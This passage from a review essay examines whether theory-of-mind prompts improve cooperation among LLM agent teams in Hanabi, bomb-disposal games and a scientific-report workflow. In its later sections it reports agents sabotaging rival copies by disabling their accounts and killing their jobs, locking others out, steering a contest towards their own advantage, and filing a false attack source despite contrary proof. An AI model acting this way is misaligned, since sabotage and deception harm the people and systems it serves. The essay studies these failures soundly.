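| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | 90 | 11.0 | – |
| Central planning program | 90 | 6.0 | – |

GPT-4 teams with the record finished in less than half the time of those without it and made about half as many invalid moves. Both groups defused every bomb. Each figure for the language models comes from only three games, but the difference in speed is much larger than the variation between games.

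The record also improved the agents' literal theory of mind. After each action, the researchers asked the agent whether a teammate knew the action's result, and accuracy rose from 60% to 80%. They also asked whether a teammate was aware of what the agent itself knew, and accuracy on that question rose less, from 64% to 69%.

Li and colleagues describe two kinds of failure that slowed the teams. In long prompts, agents overlooked rules far from the question at the end, so they tried to move between unconnected rooms or use cutters they didn't have. They also invented facts, for example by searching for a bomb the team had already defused, or by stating the order of a bomb's wires without inspecting it. Agents could spread these errors through their messages. In one game, Alpha told the others it was moving to a room it couldn't reach, which gave them a false belief about where it was going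 and what it would see there.

The record addressed both problems by repeating important facts close to the question and by preserving what agents had seen more than two rounds earlier. It listed where teammates were and what they carried, but almost nothing about what they believed. Li and colleagues suggest adding teammates' knowledge as a later extension. The large gain in speed is therefore good evidence for giving a forgetful agent a memory, but little evidence about whether the agent should think about its partners.

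Agents without the record were asked the same questions about what their teammates knew, and they still needed 28 rounds. The questions came after each action, too late to change that action, so this isn't a fair test of a theory-of-mind prompt. The result does suggest that thinking about teammates could not replace remembering where the bombs were.

### A separate step for interpreting the partner

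Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Coordination*, isolated a step about the partner. Before choosing an action, GPT-4 Turbo had to write an interpretation of its partner's last actions or current position, and the program running the agent included this text in the prompt for a move. This step is closer in form to the predict-first prompts than to Li's record, because the agent doesn't keep updating the same notes.

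Their main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which you can see everyone's cards except your own. Players try to build a sequence from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for a maximum of 25 points. They can give a limited number of hints, each telling a partner which of their cards have a certain colour or number. You have to work out why your partner gave you a particular hint, since it may mean that you should play the card or keep it safe. The team loses a life each time someone plays a wrong card, and the game ends when it has lost three.

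| GPT-4 Turbo agent | Hanabi score |
|---|---|
| With partner interpretation and answer checking | 13.3 |
| Without partner interpretation | 10.3 |
| Without either | 4.3 |

Removing the interpretation step lowered the average score by 3 points. Removing a second step, in which the model checked its chosen move for fatal mistakes, lowered it by another 6. Each average appears to come from only three games, but the differences are well above the reported margin of 0.9 points.

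The interpretation step also seemed to help in a game where two agents have to escape from a pursuer and one may need to lure it away from the other. At least one agent escaped in five of six games with the step and three of six without it. In a chasing game where the agents could see each other's positions, they always caught their target, and removing the step made them only slightly slower.

Agashe and colleagues didn't use the theory-of-mind step in Overcooked, because they expected it to add cost and delay for little benefit. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo still scored higher than agents trained by reinforcement learning in three of five kitchens. Both agents can see the whole kitchen, so an agent can usually choose its next task by looking at the counters. In Hanabi, a partner's hint carries information that an agent can't get any other way. This difference could explain why thinking about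 a partner helps in some games and not in others.

### Testing guesses about a partner

A written belief can also mislead an agent if nothing ever corrects it. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent that tests its guesses. It writes several hypotheses about another player's strategy, such as "always defects", and predicts the player's next behaviour from each one. A correct prediction earns a reward *r* of 1 and a wrong one earns −1. The hypothesis's value *V* then changes as follows:

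V ← V + 0.3(r − V)

The agent relies on a hypothesis once its value reaches 0.7. Starting from zero, four correct predictions in a row raise the value to 0.76. One wrong prediction then lowers it to 0.23, and the agent stops relying on the hypothesis.

This agent outperformed other language model agents in most of 30 test situations, including cooking together and a prisoner's dilemma. When Cross and colleagues removed parts of the design, they found that testing and refining the hypotheses was important to the agent's success in complex situations. In its standard setting, the agent makes eight model calls each time it reasons about another player, but only two after it has accepted a hypothesis.

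### What part does the instruction play?

Each of these methods adds more than an instruction. Li's record adds memory, Agashe's interpretation step lets the model write more before choosing, and Cross's agent adds memory, correction and several extra model calls. Directing attention to a partner may account for part of the gain, but none of the results above show how much.

In Hanabi, removing the answer-checking step, which had nothing to do with the partner's mind, lowered the score by twice as many points as removing the interpretation step. If Agashe and colleagues had replaced the interpretation step with a second look at the rules, the score might also have gone up, so the benefit of interpretation may not come from reasoning about the partner.

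To separate these effects, researchers could give every group of agents the same number of model calls and the same space for notes. One group would write about their partners, another would write only about the state of the game, and a third would get just the theory-of-mind instruction. Two studies from 2026 made comparisons that partly answer the question.

In *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph*, Sun, Meng and colleagues (2026) used a program to track what each Hanabi player knew and what each thought the others knew. They tested a situation in which a partner hints at a card that the agent must not play yet. To recognize that it should wait, the agent has to consider what its partner thinks the agent knows. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a fairly weak model, received the program's record as text in its prompt.

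| Record in the prompt | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Correct | 80% |
| None | 10% |
| Out of date | 12.5% |
| False | 4.2% |

The false and outdated records didn't help, so the model benefited from the facts themselves and not just from a longer prompt or a reminder that its partner had beliefs. But a program supplied those facts, and an agent with only a theory-of-mind prompt would have to work them out itself.

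The stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly only about 20% of the time, whichever record it saw. When the program used its record to rank the possible actions and the model picked from the top three, the model chose correctly every time. Each version had only about five trials, so the exact percentages mean little, and the program had already done most of the reasoning from beliefs to action. Still, the result resembles Llama 3's failures when it was told its partner's next move, because in both cases correct information in the prompt wasn't enough to produce the right choice.

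Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly in all 20 trials without the shortlist and in all 20 when it had to follow the shortlist. When it could see the shortlist but was free to ignore it, the model rejected the correct recommendation 90% of the time, which the two Gemini models almost never did. An instruction or suggestion that helps one model can therefore make another perform worse, even when the advice is correct.

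Sun and colleagues also report that Llama did significantly worse with a misleading record than with no record. It chose correctly in four of ten trials with the misleading record and six of ten with no record, a difference that could easily be chance. The published p-value of 0.011 matches a comparison between the misleading record and the correct one, with which Llama chose correctly in all ten trials.

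Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models in full games of Hanabi with two to five players. In a small preliminary experiment, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.5 points with a prompt that listed what each card could still be, and 15.4 without the lists. It averaged 16.1 when they restored the lists and told it to calculate probabilities before choosing a move. This suggests that the lists helped only when the model was told to use them, but the last prompt also included other additions, such as the number of each card in the deck, and all the runs used the same deal of cards.

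In the main experiment, this fuller prompt generally helped reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.4 points over a minimal prompt that gave only the basic state of the game. But scores fell for all but one of the non-reasoning models. Grok 3 lost 3.9 points and Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost 4.1.

Ramesh and colleagues then had four of the best reasoning models keep the record themselves. Each turn, an agent wrote down what it thought the other players knew about their own cards, and it saw these notes on its next turn. These notes were much closer to a record of other minds than Li's record was. Scores were lower than when the program supplied the deductions, by 1.2 points for o3 and 3.7 for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. o4-mini also scored about 3 points lower than it had with the minimal prompt.

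The comparison with the minimal prompt isn't quite fair, because that prompt listed what each player had learned directly from hints, while agents that kept notes had to remember or infer this. But this difference helps explain why Li's teams had the opposite result. Their record preserved facts that the agents would otherwise have lost, while the Hanabi agents' notes replaced a more reliable source. The benefit of writing down beliefs about a partner depends on how accurate the beliefs are and what the agent would have used instead.

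On a small model, training had a clearer effect than any of these prompts. Ramesh and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on rated Hanabi moves, and its score with the fuller prompt more than doubled, rising by 7.5 points. They then tested it in groups of ten on the plain version of Riedl's guessing game. Over two sets of 200 games, the trained model's groups found the hidden number 72% of the time, compared with 61% for the original model's.

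## A scientific workflow in which the prompt barely changed the results

After their six economic games, Kumar and colleagues gave the same 41 models a much longer task, in which teams of agents analysed a dataset and wrote a scientific report about it. An agent in the games usually produced only tens of tokens, while one report took between about 5,600 and 222,000 output tokens on average, depending on the model. The theory-of-mind prompt made the reports slightly more complete but had no detectable effect on their accuracy or quality.

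### Four teams and one budget

Kumar and colleagues generated the data for all four tasks themselves, so they knew what a correct report should find.

| Task | What the agents had to work out |
|---|---|
| Ecology | How the populations of several species affect one another, and when their behaviour changes for good |
| Anomaly | Which sensor readings are abnormal, including some that look odd only in context or as a group |
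| Biomarker | Which types of patient the data contain, and which biological markers predict who responds to treatment |
| Geospatial | How much of a resource lies at each point on a map, and whether using location improves the prediction |

Each run had four teams of two or three agents, which worked one after another. In an ecology run, the data team went first. Its leader wrote a plan of three to five points and gave each member a job. The members wrote and ran Python code to clean and explore the data, then discussed their progress in two rounds of two or three sentences each. The leader saw the discussion and the first 3,000 characters of each member's code output, and combined them into a file that described the data, its problems and its main patterns.

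The modelling team reads this file, builds models of the populations and explains its approach in a second file. The evaluation team tests the models and reports the results in a third. The writing team can't run code, so it writes the final paper from what the other teams have left. If the data team misses a lasting change in the populations, the modelling and evaluation teams can still find it, because they have the dataset too. But if all three miss it, the writing team can't find it.

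Teams can also send messages, ask another team for extra work or ask it to redo something from scratch, which the instructions describe as expensive. In the larger teams, a third member has a specialist role, such as analysing the model's errors.

All four teams drew on a shared budget of $0.50, $1, $2.50, $5 or $10. Each thousand tokens cost $0.0005 to read and $0.003 to write. When 30% of the money was left, agents received a warning to finish concisely, and at 15% they had to stop with whatever they had. Agents were also told that the project would fail if the money ran out before the report was complete. Depending on the condition, they could see the whole budget, only their own team's spending, or neither.

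As in the common-pool game, a team that spends freely leaves less for the teams after it, but most teams had little reason to hold back because money was rarely tight. At the stated prices, the average run cost less than $0.50 for 39 of the 41 models, and for 34 of them it would not have triggered the first warning under the smallest budget. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, averaged about 131,000 input tokens and 8,500 output tokens per run, which comes to 9 cents. Some individual runs must have cost more.

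### Sampling and scoring

Five budgets, three levels of visibility, two team sizes, four tasks and two prompts (standard and theory-of-mind) make 240 combinations. Testing every combination five times on each of 41 models would have taken 49,200 runs. Kumar and colleagues sampled 3,473 conditions, each a model paired with one combination, and carried out 17,388 runs. They drew budgets, visibility levels and tasks at random but favoured two-agent teams and the standard prompt to reduce computation.

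GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model that took no part in the experiment, graded every report from 1 to 5 on three measures. It received a list of the true facts about the dataset.

- **Completeness:** whether the report has an abstract, introduction, dataset description, methods, results, evaluation and conclusion, each with real content. A report with all seven earns a 5, and one with two or three earns a 2.
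- **Quality:** whether the methods are sound and justified, the results include specific numbers and suitable statistical tests, and the report makes use of the earlier teams' work.
- **Accuracy:** whether the findings match the true facts. A 5 requires all the major patterns, and a 1 means the report has no correct findings.

The published scores run from 0 to 1, and average accuracy was only 0.255. If a grade of 1 becomes 0 and a grade of 5 becomes 1, the average grade was about 2, which the grading instructions define as identifying few true patterns and containing substantial errors. Most of these teams therefore wrote poor science, whichever prompt they had.

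### Two narrow nulls and a small gain

Kumar and colleagues estimated the prompt's effect with a statistical model that adjusted for the other conditions and for differences between the language models.

| Outcome | Effect of the theory-of-mind prompt | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.002 | −0.001 to +0.006 |
| Quality | −0.001 | −0.008 to +0.007 |
| Completeness | +0.023 | +0.009 to +0.038 |

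The interval for accuracy includes zero and rules out an average gain of more than about 0.006, equivalent to raising one report in every 40 by a single grade. The upper limit for quality is similar, at about one report in 36. The prompt might still have had some effect on either measure, but on average it was too small to matter to anyone using the reports. A wider interval for accuracy, such as −0.10 to +0.12, would also have included zero, but it would have left open whether the prompt was very helpful or very harmful.

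Other features of the experiment made far more difference than the prompt did. In the paper's first version, from April 2026, accuracy scores were 0.08 lower on the biomarker task than on the anomaly task. That gap is more than ten times the largest gain from the prompt within the October interval.

The gain in completeness is also small. If the score is the share of the seven sections that have real content, 0.023 amounts to one extra section for about every six reports, with an interval from one in 16 to one in four. The estimate is about three standard errors from zero, so it probably didn't arise just because Kumar and colleagues tested three outcomes.

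The estimated effect on completeness changed sign between the April and October versions, which is another reason to treat it with caution. The April version covered 1,462 conditions and 34 models, and it estimated the effect at −0.009, with an interval from −0.037 to +0.017. Its conclusion described the prompt as reducing completeness, even though that interval includes zero. The October version has more than twice as many conditions, and its estimate of +0.023 lies just above the top of the earlier interval. Kumar and colleagues also added newer models and counted fewer conditions for several of the old ones, so the two datasets differ in more than size. The newer estimate deserves more weight, but it needs independent replication. The effects on accuracy and quality were close to zero in both versions.

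Unlike the games, the workflow experiment had no condition with a general instruction to reason step by step. So if the gain in completeness is real, it could come from thinking about teammates or from an extra instruction that made agents work more carefully. Without the prompt's exact wording, it's also unclear whether agents were supposed to think about their own teammates, the next team in the chain or both.

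### The flow of files between teams

A prompt could change how agents work together without changing the report. To check for this, Kumar and colleagues took 1,159 runs, about 7% of the total, that matched on every condition except the prompt, and counted how often files written by one team reached another.

None of the differences was statistically significant after a Holm–Bonferroni correction for testing several routes at once. The correction requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows, because with enough tests some differences will look significant by chance.

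The comparison is fair, but it covers a part of the workflow that had little room to change, because the instructions already required every team to read the earlier files and produce one particular file of its own. An agent that thought hard about its readers might write a clearer dataset description, explain an odd column or warn the modelling team about missing values, but the number of files would stay the same.

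Messages and requests for extra work were optional, so an effect was more likely to appear there, but agents rarely used them. The prompt could also have changed the wording of the teams' discussions. Kumar and colleagues analysed that wording using lists of 109 cooperative and 98 self-interested terms, but they compared models that had been more or less cooperative in the games, not runs with and without the prompt, and found no significant relationship. They acknowledge that the prompt may have influenced the agents' language, and that models with stronger theory of mind might respond differently.

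### How far the result extends

All 41 models have open weights and at most 70 billion parameters. The sample leans heavily towards the weaker of these models. The six that score highest on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, are recent Qwen and Gemma models. Together they account for 99 conditions, less than 3% of the total, while Gemma 3 1B, which scores lowest, accounts for 145.

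The analysis estimates one effect for all models, and models with more conditions generally count for more. Suppose a quarter of the reports came from models that gained 0.03 in accuracy, and the rest came from models that lost 0.007. The average would still be about +0.002. The narrow interval describes that average and doesn't show how much individual models differ. In the Hanabi experiments, detailed prompts helped reasoning models and hurt most of the others, so a split like this is quite possible. Estimating a separate effect for each model would help, though the strongest models have too few conditions to reveal much. Gemma 4 31B, for example, has only six.

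The study has fewer runs with the prompt than without it, but this is a lesser problem. An uneven split makes estimates less precise than an even split of the same total size, but the intervals for accuracy and quality are still narrow. The imbalance does further reduce the already small number of runs available for testing whether the prompt helps a particular model.

Two experts graded 50 of the reports, and Kumar and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.89 for completeness, 0.79 for quality and only 0.54 for accuracy. The experts apparently differed over how much credit to give a partly correct report. Average accuracy was so low that many reports must have been partly correct at best.

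The choice of AI judge also affected the scores. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded the reports from 1,239 of the conditions, using the same instructions as GPT-5.4 mini. It gave an average accuracy score of 0.395, compared with 0.255 from GPT-5.4 mini. The correlation between the two judges' scores was 0.59 for accuracy, 0.83 for completeness and 0.88 for quality.

Random grading errors can't explain why the prompt seemed to do nothing for accuracy, because they would have widened the interval, which is very narrow. A more serious possibility is that the judge misses real improvements. If it gives nearly every flawed report a 2, a team that finds one more true pattern may get the same grade as before. The April analysis is consistent with this, because after its adjustments the accuracy scores typically varied by only about 0.05. So the result is good evidence that the prompt didn't turn poor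 reports into good ones, but weaker evidence that it made no difference to the science.

The experts agreed very closely on completeness, but GPT-5.4 mini's grades differed from theirs by 0.82 points on average, the largest gap of the three. The prompt's effect on completeness is only about 0.09 points on the same scale. Random errors of this size cancel out over thousands of reports. But if the judge tends to overrate longer text and the prompt makes agents write more, some of the apparent gain would be an artefact.

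### Did the prompt really work better in earlier studies?

Kumar and colleagues contrast their result with the studies by Riedl and by Li and colleagues, which they cite as evidence that theory of mind helps agents cooperate. They suggest that the results differ because the earlier work used simpler tasks, namely guessing games. A long report is harder to produce than a number between 0 and 50, but the four experiments also measured different things.

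| Experiment | What the researchers added | How agents worked together | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riedl's guessing game | Theory-of-mind prompt, with personas | Guesses fitted together differently | No significant change in success |
| Li's bomb-disposal game | Belief scaffold about rooms and bombs | Finished in 12.3 rounds instead of 28.3 | Maximum score with or without it |
| Kumar's economic games | Theory-of-mind prompt | Choices 0.035 closer to the group's best outcome | Not analysed separately |
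| Kumar's workflow | Theory-of-mind prompt | No significant change in the flow of files | Accuracy and quality unchanged, completeness up by 0.023 |

The final column shows little sign that the prompt had a benefit that disappeared in the longer task. Riedl argues that the prompt helped indirectly through synergy, so it is understandable that Kumar and colleagues cite the paper as they do, but the evidence for that indirect effect was borderline. The workflow result is also more precise, since it rules out an average accuracy gain of even one point on a 100-point scale.

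The contrast in how the agents worked together is real, but the two measures have almost nothing in common. A count of files can't show the kind of pattern Riedl found in the agents' guesses. A closer equivalent in the workflow would be a measure of whether the teams' contributions complemented one another, for example whether the evaluation team tested what the modelling team had not or merely repeated its checks.

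Li's experiment is an even poorer match because it wasn't a guessing game and it tested a belief scaffold instead of a theory-of-mind prompt. GPT-4 teams already got the maximum score without the scaffold, so it could only improve their speed. To check for a similar benefit in the workflow, Kumar and colleagues could compare how many tokens teams used per finished report with each prompt, since their published token counts combine the two prompts.

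The comparison with their own games has the same weakness. In the games, they measured what agents chose. In the workflow, they measured how good the reports were, but the nearest equivalent to the agents' choices would be how much of the budget each team used and how much it left for the next. The prompt may have made agents as considerate in the workflow as it did in the games without improving the science, or it may have stopped working, and we can't tell which from these results.

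Even the effect sizes are closer than they look from the raw numbers. The shift of 0.035 in the games was about 16% of the residual spread, and the gain of 0.023 in completeness was about 10% of the spread, using the April figure of 0.24. The true gap is probably somewhat wider, because the workflow scores are averages over several runs, which vary less than single games.

### Completeness as a sign of cooperation

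Completeness, unlike the other two scores, depends on every team doing its part. A single careful analyst can make a report more accurate, but the report will have gaps if one team gives up or spends all the money, because the writers can't describe an evaluation that never happened. Kumar and colleagues make a similar point about models that took too much from the shared supply in the O-ring game. In the April analysis, these models also produced less complete reports.

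The extra completeness could therefore come from a small gain in cooperation that the accuracy and quality scores don't capture. For instance, the data team might have written its file with the next team in mind, or the modelling team might have stopped earlier to leave money for the writers. The second explanation is unlikely because most runs cost so little. The first also has a problem, because the quality score is higher for reports that draw on the earlier teams' work. Better files should have raised that score, but it didn't change.

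A simpler possibility is that the writing team thought about its readers and filled in sections it would otherwise have skipped. That would still be an effect of considering other minds, but it wouldn't involve cooperation between teams.

The judge's records of which of the seven sections each report contained could help separate these explanations. The writers can produce an introduction from the task description alone, but the dataset, methods, results and evaluation sections depend on the other teams' files. Better handovers would be the more likely cause if the prompt mainly added those four sections, whereas the writers would probably be responsible if it mainly added introductions, abstracts and conclusions.

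## Why an effect in a short game may not reach a long task

In Kumar's experiments, the theory-of-mind prompt moved agents slightly towards the group's best outcome in economic games but had no measurable effect on the accuracy or quality of their reports. At least six explanations are possible. Several could be true at once, but each makes a different prediction about when the prompt should start to work.

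### Agents may not use their predictions

Kumar and colleagues suspect that their models lack functional theory of mind, the ability to act well on what they know about others. On this view, an agent on the data team thinks about the modelling team when the prompt tells it to. It may even realise that the modellers won't understand an oddly named column, but it still writes the same file it would have written without the prompt.

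Newer models sometimes notice a problem but fail to act on it. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents working for different people or organisations had to deal with one another. Each agent had private documents and could reach the others only by message. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, a merchant told a shopping agent that new stock would take 18 days, while a warehouse record showed units available. The agent noticed the contradiction but still abandoned the purchase. The study catalogues kinds of failure but does not estimate how common each one is.

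Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) similarly concludes that Claude models all understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that a consensus can be wrong, but lacked a disposition to act on this "without prompting". If the models only needed a reminder, though, a theory-of-mind prompt should have helped.

The same 41 models changed their choices in the games, which is evidence against a complete gap between knowing and doing. To explain why an effect in the games may not reach the workflow, the gap would have to be wider in the workflow. That is plausible, because an agent in a game only has to turn a thought about others into a number, while an agent in the workflow has to turn it into code or several paragraphs of text.

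To test this, researchers could have each team list what the next team will need before writing its own file. If the lists are accurate but the files leave out half the items, the agents aren't using their predictions. If the lists are poor, and the files improve only when researchers supply a correct list, the predictions are the problem.

### The instructions may already divide the work

In the guessing game, agents weren't told which number to pick, so they had good reason to think about the others. Kumar's workflow left agents much less to work out. Every agent's prompt stated its role, named its teammates and listed the file that each team had to produce. The lead author's role description also listed the seven sections that the judge later looked for. When teams discussed their progress, agents were already asked under the standard instructions to give suggestions for their teammates,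 so agents without the theory-of-mind prompt also had some reason to think about one another.

There is good evidence that telling agents who has what can replace an inference they often fail to make. In Shekkizhar's legal tasks, a lead agent had to write a document with the help of specialists who held some of the files. Lead agents could see a directory of the specialists but often contacted nobody. They were much more likely to contact someone when the task named the specialist who held a missing document. One lead agent described an expert's report as "not provided", although it had never asked the specialist who held it.

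*Global Coherence* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its experiments produced the coordination failures its theory predicted. None of the tested changes to how the models ran removed these failures, but making some part of the system responsible for the missing information did.

But detailed instructions don't fully determine what agents do. Of the three outcomes, completeness was the one the instructions specified most closely, and it was the only one that improved with the theory-of-mind prompt. Agents evidently didn't always write the required sections, so another instruction could still help.

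Roles also had no detectable effect on failures in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which compared debates on the same questions with and without explicit roles. Because a debater's role doesn't determine its answer, this is weak evidence about the workflow, where a data analyst's role determines most of its job.

A direct test would run the workflow with and without the role descriptions and file names, using both prompts in each version. If those details make the theory-of-mind prompt redundant, the prompt should help when they are removed.

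### The agents may be poor data analysts

Being considerate doesn't help a team report a lasting change in an animal population if the team can't detect one. Average accuracy was very low, and a larger budget made no detectable difference to it, so the failures weren't caused by colleagues spending all the money. Adding a third member to each team raised accuracy by 0.008, which is four times the estimated effect of the theory-of-mind prompt but still tiny. The larger teams' reports were also less complete.

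Models that scored one standard deviation higher on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test wrote reports that were 0.014 more accurate. Neither mathematics test scores nor model size clearly predicted accuracy. Some of the game results were stronger predictors than any of these, so cooperation seems to matter more than skill. However, the comparison between models estimates the effects of 11 related characteristics from only 41 models, which is too few to rank them with confidence.

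Debates between agents provide clearer evidence that a lack of cooperation isn't always the main limit on performance. Pitre and colleagues gave groups of open models 7,300 tasks. On two sets of questions that required several facts, letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing group size from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

Pitre and colleagues argue that groups fail mainly because they don't recover from mistakes. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates, while failures to recover appeared in 37% of successful debates and 94% of failed ones. The second comparison is partly circular, because a group that ends with the wrong answer has necessarily failed to correct something.

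The simplest way to test how much teamwork matters in the workflow would be to give one agent the whole job, with the same tools and budget. If it did about as well as the four teams, poor analysis would more likely be what limits them. If it did much better, the teams would be losing performance that better cooperation might recover. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat teams at a much lower cost.

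Anthropic compared groups of agents with a single agent in a simpler task. Each group of four had to choose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own, and together these favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. With most models, groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, which is worse than chance. The agents had the skill to choose correctly but didn't pool what they knew.

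### One instruction may get lost among many

An instruction to think about others might have less effect as a prompt fills up with code, error messages and other rules. If so, the instruction should affect an agent's early actions more than its later ones, and repeating it should restore the effect.

Length alone probably doesn't explain Kumar's result, because no agent had to work from a single prompt for the whole run. With two agents per team, a full run needed at least 32 model calls: 4 for plans, 8 for the main work, 16 for discussion and 4 for the final files. Llama 3.3 70B processed about 131,000 input tokens per run, so its calls averaged at most about 4,100 tokens, or 3,000 words. Some calls must have been much longer, and reasoning models generated far more text, but Llama's typical prompt was fairly short.

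Competing rules are a more likely problem. The prompt warned agents about the shared budget and told them to keep their code short and avoid redundant runs. A considerate agent might want to send a colleague a warning or check an earlier result, and these rules discouraged both.

Models of this size can also fail to follow much simpler instructions. *MASLab* (2025) tested a system in which a model must list a set number of agents in a fixed format. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, formatting errors accounted for from about a fifth to more than half of the system's failures, depending on the test. In Kumar's workflow, models that were better at following instructions wrote reports that scored higher on all three measures.

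Instructions can also weaken when agents pass work on. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents delegating part of a task often dropped or changed limits, such as a maximum price or a required approval. This problem matters less when every agent receives the theory-of-mind prompt directly.

Other instructions kept their effect, with harmful results. In one of Shekkizhar's security tasks, a private memo told an agent to cover up the source of an attack. A colleague then sent proof of the true source, but the agent still filed the false one. In an Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model had four hours to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and at first did not know about one another. Every model tested began to sabotage its rivals, for example by disabling their accounts or running scripts that repeatedly shut down their work.

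These instructions gave agents a goal, whereas a theory-of-mind prompt only advises them on how to pursue one. Agents may therefore put goals ahead of advice even when the prompt is short. Researchers could separate the two effects by repeating the theory-of-mind instruction just before an agent writes its file in some runs and removing the budget rules in others.

### The models may be too weak

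None of Kumar's models had more than 70 billion parameters, and the small Llama model in Riedl's guessing game did worse with theory-of-mind instructions added to its personas. If the prompt falls short because the models are weak, it should help more as models improve, at least until they consider the other agents without being told to. After that it would add little, so a null result from a very strong model would be ambiguous unless researchers also measured how well it coordinated with a plain prompt.

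The Anthropic experiments compare several generations of Claude. In one, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. They shared a forum and a store of code, and each agent proposed changes to merge into the main version. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared a good deal of code and merged most of its changes.

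All the games were bad, whichever model built them. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Neither prompt asked agents to reason about one another, so the result doesn't show that a theory-of-mind prompt would also have failed.

Agents worked together more easily when they didn't depend on one another. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents found 266 security flaws in 15 software projects, using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the code that the separate agents had to search, and within that code the two methods were about equally efficient.

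Copies of a model also tended to make the same choice, as in the coordination games where identical agents kept colliding. In one early run, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name. In another experiment, agents sharing a computer system sent 2.4 million job requests in one run, and the system accepted only 117.

The newest models did much better in some of the tests. Groups of Mythos 5 agents solved the fact-pooling task about 85% of the time. In the fight over the program, 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But Mythos agents often locked the others out before making peace. When some Mythos 5 agents agreed to a performance contest between the languages, the agent writing in Rust thought about the other agents partly for its own advantage, looking for measures that would seem neutral to them but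 favour Rust.

Stronger models have fewer coordination problems, but they still have some. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which any of their models went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they failed to consider the other agents' goals. A theory-of-mind prompt should address this failure, but Anthropic didn't test one. Researchers could do so by adding the prompt to half of the runs and counting the truces in each half. For the scientific workflow, they would need enough runs with weak, middling and strong models to estimate the prompt's effect on each separately.

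### Errors elsewhere may swamp small gains

Suppose a report succeeds only if all four teams do their part, and each team succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the report succeeds is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The table shows how different improvements would change that chance.

| Change | Success rate of each team | Good reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 41.0% |
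| A small gain in one team | 82%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 42.0% |
| A small gain in every team | 82%, 82%, 82%, 82% | 45.2% |
| Checks that catch 40% of errors in every team | 88%, 88%, 88%, 88% | 60.0% |

A gain of two points in every team grows to more than four points overall. A gain in only one team shrinks to one point, which is very hard to detect. An experiment that only counted good reports would need about 36,000 runs with each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the one-point gain, compared with about 2,100 for the larger gain. Kumar and colleagues did 17,388 runs in total, though they used graded scores, which can reveal smaller differences.

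One very weak team can also hide improvements in the others. If three teams succeed 80% of the time and the fourth only 20%, about 10.2% of reports are good. Raising the three stronger teams to 82% increases that share to only 11.0%. If the weak team is the one analyzing data, this explanation is nearly the same as a lack of skill.

The same arithmetic shows roughly what Kumar's result rules out. If the average accuracy of 0.255 were the success rate of a four-team chain, each team would succeed about 71% of the time. Raising every team's rate by two percentage points would raise accuracy by about 0.030, five times the largest gain that fits the published interval. The interval allows only gains of less than about 0.4 points per team. Raising a single team's rate by two points would add about 0.007, just above the limit. So either the prompt helped very little at any stage, or its benefits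 did not reach the findings.

A real chain is more complicated than this because later teams can sometimes repair earlier mistakes, as Kumar's modelling and evaluation teams could. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that, without checks, a group of agents is only as reliable as its least reliable member. The 40% in the table is a round figure based on an experiment by Jia and colleagues, which *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) cites. In that experiment, systems with feedback loops neutralised more than 40% of the faults that caused one-way chains to collapse.

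Grading each of the teams' files separately would show whether later errors are hiding small gains from the theory-of-mind prompt. If the prompt improves the dataset description but not the final report, they probably are. If none of the files improves, the prompt produced no gain.

### How many failures come from misreading other agents?

The most a theory-of-mind prompt could achieve depends on how often agents fail because they misjudge one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists such misjudgements as one of six main ways an organisation's agents can fail together. The others include errors that spread from agent to agent and a tendency to conform.

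The best-known count of failures in multi-agent systems comes from Cemri and colleagues (2025), who annotated records of seven such systems at work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that, in one version of their results, they attributed about 42% of failures to the design of the system or its instructions, 37% to misalignment between agents, and the rest to poor checking or stopping at the wrong time. The misalignment category also includes conversations that go in circles and problems with tools, so the 37% should not be read as the share caused by weak theory of mind.

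Ishfaq and Melo re-examined records that Cemri's team had labelled as misalignment between agents. They kept a case only if one agent had clearly failed to account for another's knowledge, role or intentions, and the record showed what it should have done instead. In one case, a supervising agent asked for account passwords when the agent handling Spotify needed an access token.

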